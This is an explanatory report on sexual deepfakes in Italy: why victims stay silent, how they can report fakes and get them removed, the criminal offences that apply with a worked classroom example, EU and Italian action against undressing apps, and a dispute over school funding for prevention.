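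Shame keeps many of these children from asking their parents or friends for help, according to the police review of 2022. In their account of the 291 cyberbullying cases they handled in 2023, the police added that victims don't want to look weak, that some believe they deserve the insults, and that many don't know they have a right to protection. Not knowing about this right is probably a strong reason for silence about fakes too, since a teenager may assume that a picture of a body that isn't hers is not a crime.

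Children may also worry about how their parents will react. Meter surveyed 467 children aged 9 to 11 about the gaming platform Roblox and found that half had blocked strangers who asked for personal information but had not told an adult. Thirty per cent said their parents used access to devices as a reward or punishment, which Meter thinks may discourage children from reporting trouble. The survey was not about deepfakes, but the same worry could easily stop a girl who has found a fake nude of herself from seeking help. She would have to show her parents the picture, and she might lose her phone.

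Some do ask for help. Di Noto told Panorama about a student who contacted Meter because somebody had used AI to manipulate material she had posted on a well-known social network. She wanted the association's help getting the results removed.

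## Reporting, removal and criminal penalties

### What a victim can do, in order

A student who finds a fake nude of herself in a class chat should take screenshots before she asks anyone to delete it. They should show the picture, the sender's name or number, the date and, for a website, the full address. If the sender deletes the message, the screenshots may be most of the evidence investigators have. She shouldn't forward the picture, even to friends as proof. If she is under 18, her parents or teachers should take the phone to the police without copying the picture, because possessing a sexual image of a minor can be a crime even when the image is fake.

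The next step is a complaint to the Postal Police. Polizia di Stato advises victims to report immediately, because only quick action can stop the pictures from spreading further. For most of these offences, an adult victim has to file a *querela*, a formal request to prosecute, rather than just tell the police what happened. She has six months to file over a leaked real image but only three over an AI-made one, because article 612-quater does not extend the ordinary three-month limit.

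That difference is hard to justify, because someone who needs time to overcome shame needs it just as much when the picture is fake. According to ANSA, Ciardi said in October 2019 that girls had made "very many" reports of revenge porn, but Postal Police experts told Polizia Moderna that shame and fear make victims reluctant to come forward.

A complaint can also fail because nobody can identify the sender. Police usually need account data from the platform, and if the company is abroad they may have to go through foreign authorities. Even a case with a known suspect can be slow. Polizia di Stato describes a young woman from Campobasso whose ex-boyfriend had published real intimate videos of her. The investigation took a year and a half, and by then the videos had gone viral. An anonymous Telegram user would probably take longer to find, and the police might never find him.

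Meanwhile, the victim can ask the platform to remove the picture. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to offer a way to report illegal content, handle reports diligently and explain their decisions. But it sets no general deadline in hours and does not oblige platforms to search everything users post. In an encrypted chat, the company can't normally see the picture at all, so the student depends on her classmates to delete it.

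L'Indipendente complained in *Il caso Mia Moglie e la verità scomoda sulla censura dei social* (2025) that the "Mia moglie" group and the Phica forum escaped moderation for years, while platforms quickly removed posts about Palestine or suicide. The comparison is a little unfair, because software can search for words and known images but can't detect whether a woman agreed to a photograph. This makes it even more important for platforms to act when a woman reports that she didn't agree.

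Reposted copies are the hardest part of removal. Platforms can compute a hash, a digital fingerprint of a file, and block later uploads that match it. Cropping or editing the picture may defeat the match, and one company's hash won't block copies on a forum that doesn't use it. The victim has to find and report each copy that isn't blocked.

The privacy authority offers a faster procedure under article 144-bis of the privacy code. Anyone aged 14 or over can use it if they have good reason to believe that sexually explicit material about them may spread on digital platforms without their consent. Parents can apply for a child. The authority must decide within 48 hours and can order a platform to block the material.

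The authority has 48 hours to decide, so the picture may still be online after two days. The procedure works best before publication, such as when an ex-partner threatens to post a video and the victim still has the file. The student shown in the fake is in a weaker position because her classmates have already seen it. The article also refers to material "intended to remain private", the same phrase that causes problems in article 612-ter, though she could argue that she never wanted anyone to see such a picture. She could also file an ordinary data protection complaint, since her face identifies her, but that has no 48-hour limit.

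These measures do not work well against a site hosted abroad whose operator ignores letters. A court order like the one against cFake blocks such a site only in Italy. Ciardi's known remarks do not address removal or platforms' duties.

### The three offences

| Offence | What prosecutors must show | Penalty | Who starts the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 612-ter, spreading sexually explicit images | Someone spread sexually explicit images or videos, meant to stay private, without the consent of the people in them | One to six years in prison and a fine of €5,000 to €15,000 | Normally the victim, within six months |
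| Article 612-quater, spreading AI-made or AI-altered content | Someone spread AI-made or AI-altered images, videos or voices without the person's consent; the content could mislead people about whether it was genuine; the person suffered unjust harm | One to five years in prison | Normally the victim, within three months |
| Article 600-quater.1, virtual child pornography | Someone made, spread or possessed realistic pornographic images created from pictures of a minor, or parts of them | The penalties for child pornography less a third: four to eight years for production, up to two for possession, plus fines | Prosecutors, without a complaint |

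Martina Semenzato said after the "Mia moglie" scandal that the six-year maximum also applies to people who share the images, according to Prima Pagina News. This is correct, but someone who merely received a picture and passed it on commits the offence only if they did so to harm the person in it.

Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general law on AI, introduced Article 612-quater, which has applied since 10 October 2025. Prosecutors can act without a complaint when the victim is incapable because of age or illness, when the victim is a public authority targeted because of its office, or when the offence is connected with another that they must prosecute even without a complaint.

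Legal scholars have argued that article 612-ter does not cover deepfakes, because when parliament wanted to include manipulated images, as it did for child pornography, it wrote a separate provision for them. If they are right, Italy had no specific offence for sexual deepfakes of adults until October 2025.

Cavalli (2026), in *Stretta Ue ai siti che denudano, ma il divieto nasce zoppo*, reports that nine middle-school pupils in Latina were under investigation in 2023 for using an app called BikiniOff to digitally undress five 13-year-old classmates and a teacher. The law on virtual child pornography could already protect the girls. For the teacher, prosecutors would have had to rely on general offences such as defamation, as the police did with all revenge porn before 2019, according to Polizia Moderna.

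### A fake nude of a classmate

A student might use an app to make a fake nude of a classmate, keep it on his phone for a month, and then post it in the class chat with the caption "fake".

If the classmate is 18, he has committed neither of the two adult offences during that month, because both punish only spreading such images. Threatening her with the picture would be a different crime. Article 612-quater becomes relevant once he posts it, since he used AI and she did not consent. Her humiliation at school probably counts as the unjust harm the article requires, which does not have to be financial.

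The caption complicates the case because the picture must be able to mislead people about whether it is genuine. His lawyer would argue that he misled nobody, since he told everyone in the chat that it was fake. The prosecutor would answer that the image only has to be capable of misleading people, and that the caption disappears once somebody saves the picture and sends it on. The prosecutor seems to have the better argument if the caption is a line of text under a realistic picture. That argument would be weaker if the defendant had printed "FAKE" in large letters across her body. The classmate could still complain of defamation, but the penalties are much lighter.

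If she is 15, he probably committed a crime by making the picture, and possessing it can also be a crime. The law defines virtual images as those whose quality makes unreal situations look real, so the caption should make little difference. The picture must be pornographic, meaning it shows sexual activity or, for sexual purposes, a minor's sexual organs. A fake of her in underwear might therefore fall outside the provision.

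His own age also affects the penalty. Italian courts can't punish a child under 14, and a juvenile court would try him if he were between 14 and 17. Juvenile courts reduce sentences and can close a case after successful probation, so a 15-year-old is very unlikely to serve the four to eight years in the table.

The classmate's age therefore affects the case more than anything the boy did. The law has good reasons to protect children more strongly, but an 18-year-old in her last year of school is in the same classroom and group chat as classmates who are still minors, and she can do almost nothing under criminal law until the boy shares the picture.

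### Criticism of article 612-quater

Scholars welcomed the protection the 2025 law gave adults, but many dislike how parliament wrote it. Their main complaint is that the article doesn't specify what kind of harm counts, which some consider too vague for a criminal law. They would have preferred a narrower offence written for sexual deepfakes.

Under the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women, member states must by June 2027 make it a crime to produce or alter material so that a person appears to engage in sexually explicit activities, and then to make it available to the public without consent, if this is *likely* to cause serious harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the harm happened. Italy may therefore need to amend its article, at least for sexual material.

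But the harm requirement will stop few cases if judges accept humiliation and loss of control as harm. Parliament's decision to place the article among the crimes against moral freedom supports that reading, as does the government's explanatory report, which mentions a person's self-determination. The article's broad wording also covers cloned voices and fake political speeches. In some ways it goes further than the directive. It applies even when someone gives a fake to only one person, and it clearly covers a plain nude, which the directive may not, because a plain nude may not count as a sexually explicit activity.

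The AI requirement has also drawn complaints. Law 132 borrows the EU's very broad definition of an AI system, and scholars expect defendants to dispute whether a particular program meets it, especially one obtained through illegal channels. The article also doesn't cover a man who pastes a woman's face onto a nude body by hand with ordinary editing software, because he has used no AI, though the result may look just as real and hurt her just as much.

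Cavalli objects that the article always comes too late, because it can be used only after the fake has circulated and done harm. Licia Ronzulli, a deputy speaker of the Senate, had defended the article after the discovery of the forum with nudes of Francesca Barra. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, she said that complaints used to be a formality because offenders got away with it, and that they now face up to five years in prison. She is right about the maximum, but a longer sentence doesn't help police identify an anonymous user.

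Cavalli's objection is harder to answer for adults. Parliament could make it a crime merely to create a sexual deepfake of an adult, as it is when the victim is a minor. That would help a woman who discovers a folder of fakes of herself on a colleague's computer. It would also let the police investigate private files that nobody else has seen, which some people would find excessive. The case for such an offence still looks strong when the person depicted is real and recognisable, because a private fake can become public with one click and the victim cannot prevent it.

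Bill C. 2580, in the lower house, addresses websites. Its explanatory text, published by the Camera dei Deputati, cites the discovery of numerous sexist sites and notes that site operators, not just users, often publish illegal content. An operator who posts a fake himself can already fall under article 612-quater, but one who only hosts what others upload is harder to convict.

### Action against the apps

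The authorities can also act against the tools before a picture spreads. On 1 October 2025 the privacy authority issued an order against the British Virgin Islands company behind the Clothoff app, and at the same time opened an inquiry into undressing apps in general. Such an order can stop a company from processing Italians' data, but it deals with one service at a time, and a similar app can appear under another name.

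According to Cavalli, EU Regulation 2026/1744 bans selling or using systems that generate intimate images, video or audio of a recognisable person without that person's consent. Victims don't have to prove harm, and the ban applies even if no picture circulates. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on the regulation on 7 May 2026, two days after Meloni posted the fake picture of herself. It has applied since 2 December.

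However, the ban probably won't apply to the boy in the example. The AI Act's duties for users generally exclude personal, non-professional activity, so the likely targets are companies.

The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites in the EU were still reachable on the day the ban took effect, according to a Politico report that Cavalli cites. This shows that most of the big operators had not left voluntarily, but a first-day check is too early to show that enforcement has failed. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no enforcement authority for the ban, and eleven other countries had appointed theirs only provisionally.

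Advertisements for undressing apps may be an easier target than the sites. Eighty-one members of the European Parliament have asked for investigations into what they say are thousands of these advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, has offices and a lot of money in the EU, while the people behind an undressing site may be impossible to find.

The ACN is responsible for enforcement in Italy. Law 132 named it and the Agency for Digital Italy as the two national authorities for AI, and a decree of October 2026 gave it responsibility for supervising the market. Cavalli objects that the prime minister appoints and can dismiss the ACN's director, while the independent privacy authority, which had stopped Clothoff, now has only a narrow role under the AI Act.

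That is a serious concern for AI supervision in general, for instance if the government's own use of AI were in question. It is less worrying here, since it's hard to see why a prime minister who has been a target of sexual deepfakes would protect the apps that make them. The ACN's limited experience in this area is a more practical problem. The privacy authority has already acted against one of these companies, whereas most of the ACN's work has been on networks and cyberattacks.

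On 9 July 2026, after the deal but before the start of the ban, Ciardi, the ACN's second in command, called for light regulation that still controls extreme risks. An early test will be how the ACN treats general image tools, which have many legitimate uses but can also digitally undress people in photos unless their makers add safeguards.

### Education and the disputed four million euros

In her forum speech, Ciardi was speaking about AI in general when she called for education. Education matters particularly for school deepfakes, because the maker is often a boy whom the courts can barely punish but whom a teacher sees every day.

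Money for that education became a political issue in the autumn of 2026. A headline from 19 November, reproduced by Zazoom, read *La cyber security si mangia i fondi contro gli abusi sulle donne* ("Cybersecurity is eating the funds against the abuse of women", 2026). A reader could easily conclude that the money had gone to an agency like Ciardi's.

The headline appeared on the day of reports that the Senate had passed the government's school decree by 80 votes to 46 (Feleppa, 2026, *Decreto Scuola, via libera del Senato con 80 sì e 46 no*). The decree moved four million euros from educational work against gender violence to the fund against cyberbullying, according to Zazoom's *Dal decreto scuola spariscono 4 milioni per il contrasto alla violenza* (2026). That fund belongs to the education ministry and pays for prevention in schools (Ministero dell'Istruzione e del Merito, 2025), so the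 money was almost certainly for lessons about online bullying, not for protecting networks.

Politicians still disagree about whether this was a cut. The opposition Democratic Party called it a three-card trick, while the ministry denied reducing resources for combating gender violence, according to Italpress' *Dl Scuola, il Mim "Nessun taglio alle risorse* (2026). The Socialist Party's newspaper Avanti (2026) put the loss at eight million. Catania's *Violenza sulle donne, Cgil* (2026) reports that on 25 November the Syracuse branch of the trade union CGIL said the decree confirmed the cut and asked the government to reverse it.

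The ministry has since assigned three million euros to regional school offices for teaching respect and preventing gender violence, according to Zazoom's *Educazione al rispetto e contrasto alla violenza di genere* (2026). This funding shows that the work continues, but not whether schools would otherwise have received more.

The transfer may matter less to victims of sexual deepfakes than the headline suggests, because sharing a fake nude in a class chat is also cyberbullying. A good lesson on cyberbullying could teach pupils that making a fake nude of a 15-year-old is a crime and that victims can go to the police. But it may not address why a boy wanted to make a fake nude of a classmate, which is closer to what the gender violence money was for.
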